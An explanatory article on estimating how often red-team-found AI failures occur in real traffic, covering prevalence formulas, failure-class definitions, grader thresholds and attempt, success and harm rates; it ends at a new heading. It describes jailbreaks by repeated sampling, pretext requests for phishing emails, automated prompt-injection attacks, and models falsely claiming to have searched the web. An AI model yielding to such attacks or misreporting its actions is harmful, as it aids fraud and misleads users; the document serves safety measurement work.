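# How Often Failures Found by Red-Teaming Occur in Real Use of AI Systems

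## Why finding a failure does not tell you how often it happens

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately searching for inputs that make an AI model fail. A failure might be a chatbot explaining how to make a poison, insulting the person it is talking to, or claiming to have run a web search that it never ran. Some members of a red team are specialists in a field such as biology or computer security, others are generalists who can look for any kind of failure, and many use other AI models to write inputs. A red team can adapt its approach to the system it is testing, unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, this is a key advantage of red-teaming.

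Red-teaming produces a set of examples, each recording an input that led a particular model to produce a bad output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming of this kind as a type of "existence proof". One example is enough to show that the model can fail in this way, but not how often the failure occurs in production traffic, meaning the conversations and tasks that real users run on a deployed model. A developer deciding what to fix first, or whether to hold back a release, needs to know whether the failure happens once a year or once a minute.

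### What a red team's percentages measure

When red teams report a percentage, it is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced the bad output. The attacks are inputs that people chose because they looked likely to work, so the rate depends heavily on how good those choices were.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment with automated red-teaming, used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. At first, the question writer was only prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and 3.7% of the half a million questions it produced drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained it further, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the share rose to over 40%. By then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible",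 because the question writer had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The failure share rose more than tenfold because the search improved, while the chatbot stayed the same, and neither figure estimates how often users would have met an offensive reply.

Repeated tries also raise the measured success rate above the rate a user who asks once would face. Models usually answer with some randomness, so the same input can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published attack whose inventors generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat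 at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with a single try, though it used a different judge.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment on a set of deliberately difficult prompts, so it failed on about 18% of them. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break the harassment policy before any other safety layer is applied. The failure rate on the difficult prompts is about 320 times the estimated rate in ordinary traffic. The traffic estimate is uncertain, because *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that one such estimate for an earlier model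 was off by a factor of 21. Even if the GPT-5.5 estimate were too low by that factor, the rate on the difficult prompts would still be about 15 times higher.

OpenAI regularly warns readers that finding a failure does not tell them how often it happens. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that selection can also distort comparisons between models. Two older models refused fewer of the attacks in one fixed set. OpenAI expected this because the attackers had built those prompts to break earlier models.

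### The prevalence identity

The quantity that everyone wants is prevalence, the share of all counted units (messages, conversations or users) in which the failure occurs. For single inputs it has a simple form:

prevalence = Σₓ p(x) × f(x)

Here x ranges over every possible input, p(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn production input is x, and f(x) is the probability that the model fails when it receives x. "Input" means everything the model receives, including the earlier part of the conversation. A red team that tries a particular input many times learns f(x) for that input but nothing about p(x).

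If the red team averages its results, it gets Σₓ q(x) × f(x), where q(x) is the probability that the red team tries input x and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on it. A good red team mostly tries inputs where f is large, so this average is usually far higher than the failure rate in real use. It can also be too low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which the model fails only on a kind of input that testers almost never try and users send almost all the time. The testers can run thousands of inputs, see no failures, and release a model that fails constantly. Without some assumption that links q to p, the distribution of inputs in real use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

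To see how far apart q and p are in practice, Kaur compared two standard collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public set of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, prompts in the collections resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The collections may resemble what actual attackers write much more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public set of real attacks to check this against.

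Software engineers addressed a version of this problem decades ago. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) called the list of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies its "operational profile". They distinguished two functions of system testing, checking that the software works well enough to pass on and discovering the inputs on which it fails, and treated the second as separate from measuring reliability. To measure a failure rate, testers should draw test cases in proportion to the operational profile. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) similarly distinguishes stress-testing AI models in situations that hardly ever arise from predicting which failures will occur in use and how often.

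Musa and Ackerman also let testers favor inputs that are more likely to expose new failures, as long as they correct for it afterwards. In the project they describe, the correction factor was two, so they expected the failure rate in the field to be half the rate in testing. The evidence so far is against a stable factor for AI models that every red-team score could be divided by. Williams and colleagues checked whether scores on difficult prompts at least moved in the same direction as real rates from one OpenAI model to the next. Among failures whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the scores moved in the same direction 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

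Nobody can list every possible message to a chatbot, so for a single known failure it helps to group inputs. The trigger is the kind of input or situation in which the failure can occur. If the failure occurs only where the trigger is present, the long sum collapses into a product:

prevalence = trigger frequency × conditional failure rate

Trigger frequency is the share of production traffic that contains the trigger. The conditional failure rate is how often the model fails when the trigger is present.

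An imaginary assistant handles 100 million conversations a week. The trigger for a failure appears in 1 conversation in 200,000, or 500 a week. The model fails in 30% of those, or 150. The prevalence is therefore 1.5 failures per million conversations.

Even if a red team measured the 30% failure rate exactly, it would still know very little about the 150 failures a week, because that number also depends on how often the trigger appears in real use. If the trigger appeared in 1 conversation in 200, the model would fail 150,000 times a week. If it appeared in 1 in 200 million, the model would fail about once every seven weeks. The red team's data would be the same in both cases, though the number of failures differs by a factor of a million.

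The 30% is also an average over the different versions of the request that users write. Suppose that 400 of the 500 conversations contain a blunt version, on which the model fails 15% of the time, and 100 contain an elaborate version, on which it fails 90% of the time. The blunt version then produces 60 failures and the elaborate version 90, for the same total of 150. A red team would naturally report the elaborate version, because it causes failures so often. Multiplying its 90% failure rate by all 500 conversations would predict 450 failures a week, three times the actual number, even if the trigger frequency were right.

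### Units and denominators

A rate also needs a unit, and the same events give different rates in different units. Suppose that each conversation with the imaginary assistant contains five replies, that each failed conversation contains one bad reply, and that 20 million people use the assistant in a week. The 150 failures then look like this:

| Unit counted | Total in a week | Number with the failure | Rate per million |
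|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 million | 150 | 0.3 |
| Conversations | 100 million | 150 | 1.5 |
| Users, if 150 different people meet it once each | 20 million | 150 | 7.5 |
| Users, if 30 people meet it five times each | 20 million | 30 | 1.5 |

Real figures spread in the same way. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07% of the users active in a given week but 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot it is 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. A headline writer can pick a number five or seven times larger by picking the unit. (Both pairs describe what users write, so in the terms used here they are trigger frequencies. How often the model then responded badly is a separate figure.)

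A per-user rate also depends on the period it covers. If the imaginary assistant's failure affects 150 new people every week and its user base stays the same, it affects 7.5 users per million in a week and 390 per million in a year.

Users receive individual responses, so the relevant figure for them is the share of responses that fail. Sometimes this cannot be calculated from the published share of prompts that produced a failure. Kaur gives an example from the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

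A low failure rate can still produce many failures. At 1.5 per million conversations, the imaginary assistant fails about once every 67 minutes. Most developers could tolerate that if the failure were a tasteless joke, but not if it were working instructions for a chemical weapon. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on the chance that a failure happens even once across all the queries a deployed model receives.

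### From "it exists" to "it is common"

Inferring that a failure is common because a red team found it requires several premises besides the finding itself. People make this inference easily, but any of the premises can be false even if the finding is correct. Each family of measurement methods tests a different premise.

1. Real users run into the trigger at all. Log search tests this by looking through stored conversations for the known failure or the situation that sets it off.
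2. They run into it often, because the red team's prompt resembles things that people write. Prompt-likelihood methods test this with a user model, a language model trained to assign probabilities to what users write.
3. The model fails on users' versions of the trigger about as often as on the red team's. Replay tests this by giving a new model the opening part of real conversations and counting the failures in what it writes next.
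4. The failures add up to a noticeable share of all use. Log classification tests this by having a grader, either a person or a model, label conversations from production traffic as containing the failure or not.
5. A test with hundreds or thousands of inputs is a fair guide to what happens over millions. Extrapolation tests this by measuring how failure probabilities vary across a small set of inputs and projecting how high the worst ones will climb in a much larger set.

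The listed methods overlap. Replaying a fair sample of traffic gives the prevalence directly, with no separate estimate of the trigger frequency. Extrapolation can leave the trigger frequency unknown. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and in their experiments on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they had a language model write the queries. Those forecasts cover what happens when many more queries of that kind arrive, but estimating how many such queries real users send requires separate data.

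## Deciding what counts as the same failure

A red team's finding is a single transcript, and that exact transcript may never occur again. Counting how often the failure happens in production traffic requires deciding which other conversations contain the same failure. The failure class is the set of events to be counted. Choosing a different class can change the count a thousandfold, even with the same model, users and logs.

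### From one transcript to a class

Suppose that a red-teamer tells the imaginary assistant, which handles 100 million conversations a week, that she trains bank staff to spot scams. She asks for an email from the bank that would get a customer to enter a password. The assistant writes a convincing phishing email, a message that impersonates a trusted sender to steal information. The developer could define the failure class in at least five ways, with these invented counts:

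| Failure class | What it includes | Failures in a week | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The red-teamer's request, word for word | 3 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | The same request with the same excuse, in other words | 400 | 4 |
| Category of requests | Any request for a phishing email, with or without an excuse | 6,000 | 60 |
| Behavior | Any conversation in which the assistant writes a phishing email | 15,000 | 150 |
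| Cause | Any harmful answer that the assistant gives only because the user claimed a suitable job | 40,000 | 400 |

The count for the exact prompt is nearly useless. If the developer blocks that sentence, the count falls to zero while hundreds of people still get the model to write a phishing email by wording the request differently.

Widening the class of failure from paraphrases to the whole category changes both the trigger frequency and the conditional failure rate in the prevalence identity. Suppose 500 conversations contain a paraphrase and the assistant fails in 80% of them, while 60,000 contain some request for a phishing email and it fails in 10% of those. The trigger frequency is 120 times as high for the category and the conditional failure rate is one-eighth as high, so the number of failures rises by a factor of 15, from 400 to 6,000. The developer therefore has to measure both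 factors for the same class.

Different kinds of request can trigger behavior in this class. Some users paste in a phishing draft and ask for better grammar or a translation without calling it phishing. To find these cases, the developer has to look at what the assistant wrote, not just search for suspicious requests.

The class defined by cause is larger than the others but doesn't include all of their cases. It might include 2,000 of the 15,000 phishing emails, plus 38,000 other harmful answers, such as malware for self-described security researchers. It leaves out the 13,000 phishing emails that the assistant would have written anyway. The cause is also hard to see in a transcript, because a user can mention a job that didn't affect the answer. To check, the developer would have to rerun the conversation several times without the mention of the job and see whether the assistant refuses.

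Which class to use depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know whether a prompt is spreading online can just count its paraphrases. The developer needs the behavior class to learn how much phishing the assistant produces, while an engineer choosing what to retrain would rather group failures by cause.

### Cases near the boundary

However broadly the class is defined, graders will find conversations that fit it only partly. For example, the assistant may refuse to write a phishing email but then list the features that make such emails convincing. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer, scores harm from 0 to 100 and counts a run if it scores at least 50, which means partly harmful behavior.

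Moving such a cutoff can change the rate considerably. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the harmfulness of 1,040 responses to attacks on a scale of 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

It is harder to decide whether fiction counts as a failure. For less severe requests, such as fake news, Wan and colleagues required that the content could plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes and clearly labeled fiction did not count. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Fake news works only if people believe it, and nobody would believe this story. But a phishing email in a novel works as well as any other once someone copies it out. A sensible rule is to judge fiction by the harm the passage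 could do outside the story.

A harmful answer can also be wrong. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted an answer if the model agreed and gave steps toward the goal, even if the steps would not work. They did not count a reply that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce. A stricter rule that counted only working instructions would need graders who can tell whether the instructions work. The researchers found correctness difficult to judge even with a written rule, because a grader who can program can judge code but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

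Sometimes an output counted as a failure in red-teaming would be a legitimate response to a real user. If a red-teamer gets a phishing email by claiming to need it for security training, the transcript would look the same if the claim were true. The developer has to decide whether the class covers all text that could do harm or only answers that break its usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from an earlier study that left this unclear and had reported attack success rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models. They judged that a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study's adult content category included a request for tips on using dating apps.

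The simplest solution for the phishing class is probably to count every phishing email and record separately whether the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason. Readers can then subtract the cases they don't regard as failures.

If a model writes a phishing email and then revises it nine times in the same conversation, that is one failure when the developer counts conversations and ten when it counts replies. With either unit, graders also need to know how much of a conversation to read. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of attacks on applications built from AI agents, recommends judging the complete episode. In one of its tests, an agent rejected the attacker's request but then accepted a claim that the attacker had authorization, and confidential values leaked. A grader who stopped reading at the refusal would have missed the failure. In another test, the attacker got feedback that helped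 it refine its request but never got the password or key it was after, so treating progress as success would have meant counting a failure that did not happen.

### How far the count moves

Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines the event being counted, so a judge that also flags borderline answers gives the same model a higher failure rate. Comparisons between models would still hold if a looser rule raised every model's rate by the same factor. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, provides data on whether it does.

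Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing means sending the same prompts to a model many times, much as engineers stress a component to make rare faults appear sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts from a publicly available safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, and sent each one 100 times, for 9,000 responses per model. Broadwater set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. Another language model gave each response a single label. "Harmful" meant the response provided harmful guidance or content. "Non-refusal" meant the response never explicitly refused a harmful request, even if it gave no direct instructions. This label covered hedging, academic overviews, and explanations that swapped in a fictional target. "Gibberish" meant the response was incoherent.

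Broadwater then calculated the expected number of failures per 100,000 queries under three definitions, for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B:

| Definition | What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Harmful | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Medium | Harmful or non-refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Broad | Harmful, non-refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

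Gemma has more failures than GPT-OSS under every definition, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which one is used, because the two models fail in different ways. About 14% of Gemma's responses were non-refusals and none were gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced 0.5% non-refusals and 6% gibberish. Counting non-refusals as failures therefore multiplies Gemma's count by 3.6 but hardly changes GPT-OSS's, whereas counting gibberish multiplies GPT-OSS's count by 4.6. So no single factor can convert strict counts into broad ones for both models.

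Ordinary users would never send most of the 90 benchmark prompts, so these figures don't measure how often the failures occur in real use. The line between a safe answer and a non-refusal also depends on how one model applies a rubric. Broadwater reviewed 100 random labels by hand and recommends checking that line separately, because the failure rates are especially sensitive to it.

The spread can be much wider. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 models with every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks, all of which base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI companies. For the same responses to one set of prompts, the share rated unsafe was about 12% with the strictest scoring method and 97% with the loosest. The strictest method rated a response unsafe only if it contained specific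 harmful details, while the loosest treated almost any answer as unsafe.

The scoring methods disagreed most on borderline prompts like those described above. Some prompts asked how a privacy violation works, and others asked how a person might react to one. Some responses refused but still explained the topic. One method counted a response as a failure only if it gave step-by-step detail, while another counted the same response as a failure if it gave any substantial explanation.

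### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities. They give the example of a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Even if both numbers were exactly right, the comparison wouldn't show which drug is better. Comparing one model's failure rate on paraphrases of the phishing prompt with another model's failure rate on all phishing requests is the same mistake.

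The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that the measured rate must reflect the quantity it is supposed to measure. The test prompts must be examples of the intended kind, and the judge must apply the intended criteria. Judges also make mistakes in applying those criteria, and these need a statistical correction. To make both conditions checkable, Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to write down what counts as success, which distribution of goals the attacks come from, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

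A precise definition of failure is not enough. The researchers imagine defining undesirable behavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Every grader would agree on the count, but it would have nothing to do with safety. The definition lacks what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is named after.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Red-teaming papers do worse at this. Of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

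Bean and colleagues advise researchers to measure the parts of a composite concept separately, which matters for broad failure classes. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used the results of 81 models on 398 prompts to test whether the HarmBench collection measures a single tendency to refuse. They found that it doesn't. After accounting for the properties of each prompt, they could predict the results clearly better with separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text than with one score per model. The prediction error, measured as log-loss, fell from 0.322 to 0.258. Two models with the same overall score can therefore fail on different things, and a drop in the total doesn't mean that every kind of failure has become rarer.

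Benchmarks agree more on some classes of failure than on others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether different benchmarks rank the same models in the same order within one category of harm. The average correlation was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This analysis was exploratory and covered 13 models, but it suggests that a count of "privacy failures" means little without a written definition. Phishing is a kind of fraud, so it is probably one of the easier classes to define.

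### How epidemiologists handle doubtful cases

Epidemiologists also count events that are hard to classify, and they begin by writing a case definition. The CDC's *Lesson 1*, part of a training course from the US public health agency, describes this as a standard set of criteria for deciding whether someone has a given condition. According to the CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions*, the criteria in an outbreak cover the person, place, time and clinical features. For an AI failure, the equivalents would be the users and products included, the model version, the dates, and the features a grader must find in the conversation. The definition should also exclude the red team's own tests, which would otherwise appear in the logs as real failures.

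Many case definitions have levels of certainty. The middle column below summarizes a 1996 US definition of measles, and the last column shows how a developer might adapt the idea.

| Level | Measles | Phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Fever with a rash | An automatic filter flags the conversation |
| Probable | All the listed symptoms, but no informative laboratory test and no link to a confirmed case | A grader finds that the reply meets the written criteria |
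| Confirmed | A positive laboratory test, or all the listed symptoms and a link to a confirmed case | A fraud specialist agrees that the email could deceive its recipient |

A case can move between levels. When a laboratory result arrives, a suspected case becomes either confirmed or "not a case". Investigators don't have to decide a doubtful case on the first day, and the published count can show how many of the cases are still doubtful.

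Wan and colleagues' results show why the middle levels are worth keeping. They ran eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 responses. All eight accepted 10 responses as successful attacks and rejected 918, and they split on the remaining 112. The human annotator found 48 successes, 39 of them among the 112. Counting only the responses that all eight graders accepted would have given 10 failures, and counting every response that any grader accepted would have given 122. The human labels came from one person, so 48 isn't definitive either, but most of the failures were clearly among the responses the graders disagreed on.

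The purpose of the count determines how strict the definition should be. For rare and dangerous diseases such as plague, the CDC recommends a broad definition that catches nearly every true case along with some false ones. Investigators looking for the source of an outbreak prefer a strict definition, because including people with a different illness would mislead them. Similarly, a developer monitoring whether its model helps users with chemical weapons should start from suspected cases, while one studying what causes a failure should use confirmed ones.

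The analogy with measles is limited because a laboratory can detect the measles virus, but no laboratory test can show whether an email is deceptive enough to count as a failure. A few AI failures can be checked in a similar way. If the assistant claims to have searched the web, for example, the record of its tool use shows whether it did. For the rest, a better comparison is Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness with no distinctive laboratory findings. A case is confirmed if the child has had a fever for at least five days and has at least four of five listed signs, and there is no more reasonable explanation for the illness. A checklist like this makes graders more consistent, but their consistency doesn't prove that the checklist is right.

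### Fixing the definition, and what a fixed definition misses

The main argument for settling the definition before counting is that a later change to it can look like a change in how often failures occur. In 1993, US health authorities widened the definition of AIDS, mainly by adding people with HIV whose blood tests showed severe damage to the immune system. The CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* (1994) reports that the number of cases rose 111% in a year, from 49,016 to 103,500, while cases that met the old definition fell by 2%.

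Publishing the definition before counting also stops people from choosing the one that gives the result they want. In Broadwater's data, someone promoting GPT-OSS could correctly report that Gemma fails 11 times as often, while someone defending Gemma could correctly report 2.5 times by using a different definition. OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates use categories that the company froze in advance.

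It is hard to write a good definition before seeing any cases. Wan and colleagues therefore labeled 520 responses from an earlier run as a pilot and used that experience to write their criteria. They froze the criteria before labeling the 1,040 responses in the study, and they left the pilot out of the results. A developer could use one week of traffic as a similar pilot.

The objection to a frozen definition is that it can miss new forms of the same failure. If the developer trains the assistant to refuse to write phishing emails, scammers may start asking for phone scripts instead. The count of phishing emails could then fall almost to zero while the assistant helps just as many scammers as before. Epidemiologists have had to revise definitions too. The CDC published its first definition of SARS in March 2003, when nobody knew the cause, and relied on symptoms together with travel or contact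 with a case. Within weeks it added laboratory criteria for a newly identified coronavirus, and by June it had changed the definition several more times.

Leaving the class open can catch new variants. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, the grader scores unpredicted harmful behavior the same way as behavior the researchers expected. This works well for discovery but poorly for measuring a trend, because the total depends on what each grader regards as harmful.

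It is better to keep the frozen definition for the trend, add a new version when variants appear, and publish both counts for a while. The AIDS figures were useful because the CDC did this. The count under the old definition was not exact, because once a patient had qualified through a blood test, a later illness that would have met the old criteria could go unreported. Part of the jump in 1993 was also a backlog, since 56% of the cases reported that year had been diagnosed in earlier years.

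AI developers can avoid both problems for as long as they keep the logs. They can apply each definition separately to the same stored conversations, and assign every failure to the week it happened rather than the week someone found it. If a developer discovers the phone scripts in March, it can still count how many the assistant wrote in January.

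## Attempts, successes and harms are three different rates

Once a developer has defined a failure class, it can count how many phishing emails the imaginary assistant writes in a week. The count depends on how many people ask for one and how often the assistant agrees, and one can rise while the other falls. The count doesn't measure whether anyone falls for the emails.

The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which a user tries to bring about the failure. The success rate is the share of those attempts in which the model produces it, so a success for the user is a failure of the model. The harm rate is the probability that such a failure leads to actual damage outside the conversation, such as a stolen password. Together they give:

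harms per conversation = attempt rate × success rate × probability of harm given success

For deliberate misuse, the attempt is the trigger, so the prevalence is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate. The harm rate is the prevalence multiplied by the average number of harms per failure. That average can be greater than one, because one failure can harm several people, as when a scammer sends the same email to a thousand addresses.

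### A fix that works while harm rises

In an earlier example, 60,000 of the assistant's 100 million weekly conversations contained a request for a phishing email, and the assistant complied with 10% of them. Suppose 2% of the resulting emails cause somebody to lose money or a password. The developer then trains the assistant to refuse more often, which halves the success rate. In the same month, a popular video about AI scams triples the number of people who try.

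| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a week | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Success rate | 10% | 5% |
| Phishing emails written | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Probability of harm given success | 2% | 2% |
| Harms in a week | 120 | 180 |

Harm is up by half even though the assistant is twice as hard to misuse. Without the fix there would have been 18,000 emails and 360 harms a week, so the fix prevented 180 harms a week. A developer that tracked only the number of phishing emails might wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

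This calculation assumes that the harm rate stays at 2%, which may be too optimistic. Extra refusals probably discourage curious people more than criminals. In the worst case, nobody would have sent any of the 9,000 emails that the fix prevented. The other 9,000 would then cause the same 360 harms as before the fix, a harm rate of 4%.

### Success per attempt and success per user

A fix can also increase the number of attempts, because people who get a refusal often ask again. Suppose 10,000 people want a phishing email, and each asks up to ten times but stops once the assistant complies. If each request has a 10% chance of working, 65% of people (1 − 0.9¹⁰) eventually get an email. They make about 65,000 attempts and get about 6,500 emails, so the success rate per attempt is still 10%.

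If the developer halves the success rate to 5%, 40% of these people still get their email. The number who succeed falls by 38% instead of 50%, and the number of attempts rises to about 80,000 with no new users.

Published attack success rates often don't distinguish attempts from users. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that work, but it usually means the share of goals that attackers reach. A goal counts as reached even if only one of a hundred tries works.

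Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much repeating a request raises the chance of a successful jailbreak. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse.) They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the old Llama 2 7B model. Their stricter grader was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. It counted no successes when they sent each request once, but when they sent each request 100 times, it counted at least one success for half of them.

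That figure of one half may be too high, because a grader's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 100 tries each, even if the model never failed. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this effect but did not establish how accurate their grader was.

The retry formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working. Anthropic published results that show how far off this can be in the system card for its Claude Opus 5 model (2026). The tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of several scenarios, and the model ran without its additional safeguards:

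| Test | Attempts that worked | Scenarios in which at least one attempt worked |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The rates per attempt are almost identical, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 computer scenarios. If all 2,800 attempts in the computer test had been equally likely to work, the attacker should have succeeded in about nine scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. Applying the retry formula to an average rate therefore overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed, unless every target is equally vulnerable.

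Chouldechova and colleagues saw the opposite when they made Llama 2's answers more random. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose, because many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

Anthropic adds that its test is deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. But one instruction hidden on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, which can produce thousands of attempts. A developer needs usage data to convert success per attempt into success per user, because only that data can show how many times real people try.

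### How often people try

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, used automatic scores for toxic language to count jailbreak attempts in 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. They classified a conversation as an unsuccessful jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5 and the model's side did not, and as a successful one if both sides did. They counted 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks and 36,288 successful ones. By this measure, 5.0% of conversations contained an attempt, and 33% of attempts succeeded.

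Neither number is a good estimate of deliberate misuse. The researchers ignored users' intent because it is hard to judge from a log. They can therefore count someone who swears at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet as a failed jailbreaker and miss someone who politely asks for help making a nerve agent. About 78,000 of the conversations also came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, though most of those the researchers sampled were not jailbreak attempts.

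The trend over time is more informative than the levels. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly stable, while the toxicity of the replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. The researchers attribute the fall to model updates. This pattern is consistent with a steady attempt rate and a lower success rate. With a log of only the toxic replies, the researchers could not have told whether attempts had become less successful or less frequent.

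The measured rate depends heavily on which conversations can be sampled. *ShareChat* (2025) covers conversations that users of five chatbots had made public. Among 104,107 of them, 6.8% to 9.7% contained toxic content from the user, depending on the detector. The share of toxic conversations was about 3% to 4% for Perplexity, an AI search service, and 11% to 13% for Grok, xAI's chatbot. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) covers dialogues with companion chatbots that people had shared on Reddit. In 26.78% of them, a moderation tool rated some content as extremely harmful, and users started most of it. The two samples differ in who uses the products and what people choose to share, so none of these percentages applies to chatbot use in general.

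Public logs are even weaker on attempts per user. WildChat's creators collected conversations by offering free access to the models, and the data identify users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Several people in one office can therefore be counted as one user, and one person who moves between home and work can be counted as two. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations, warns that this is far less reliable than the account logins available for Microsoft's chatbot. The paper excludes 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 each. It also excludes everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of the huge spikes in activity that did not look like conversation.

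A survey can count people directly. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in the summer of 2024. Of the 834 people included in the reported percentages, 13.7% had tried once to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and 14.0% had tried several times. Together, these two groups make up about two-thirds of the 351 people who had ever met a refusal.

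These figures cover everything the respondents had ever done, so they are weak evidence of the share of conversations that contain an attempt. They also rely on people's memory and honesty. Most of the attempts were probably harmless, because respondents were about equally likely to cite fun, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a search for information. One person was writing a book with a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

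AI companies have the complete logs but publish little that an outsider could use to calculate an attempt rate. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website on its safety practices, reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition). These figures come without the total number of accounts. Bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, but that could reflect more misuse, more customers or better detection. The 2026 edition also lists more grounds for bans, adding violations of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries to violations of the usage policy.

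Companies occasionally give a denominator. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a new restriction on certain requests related to AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic withdrew the restriction after protests. The estimate measures how often requests would trigger the restriction, and many of the people making them presumably had ordinary reasons.

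### When nobody intends the failure

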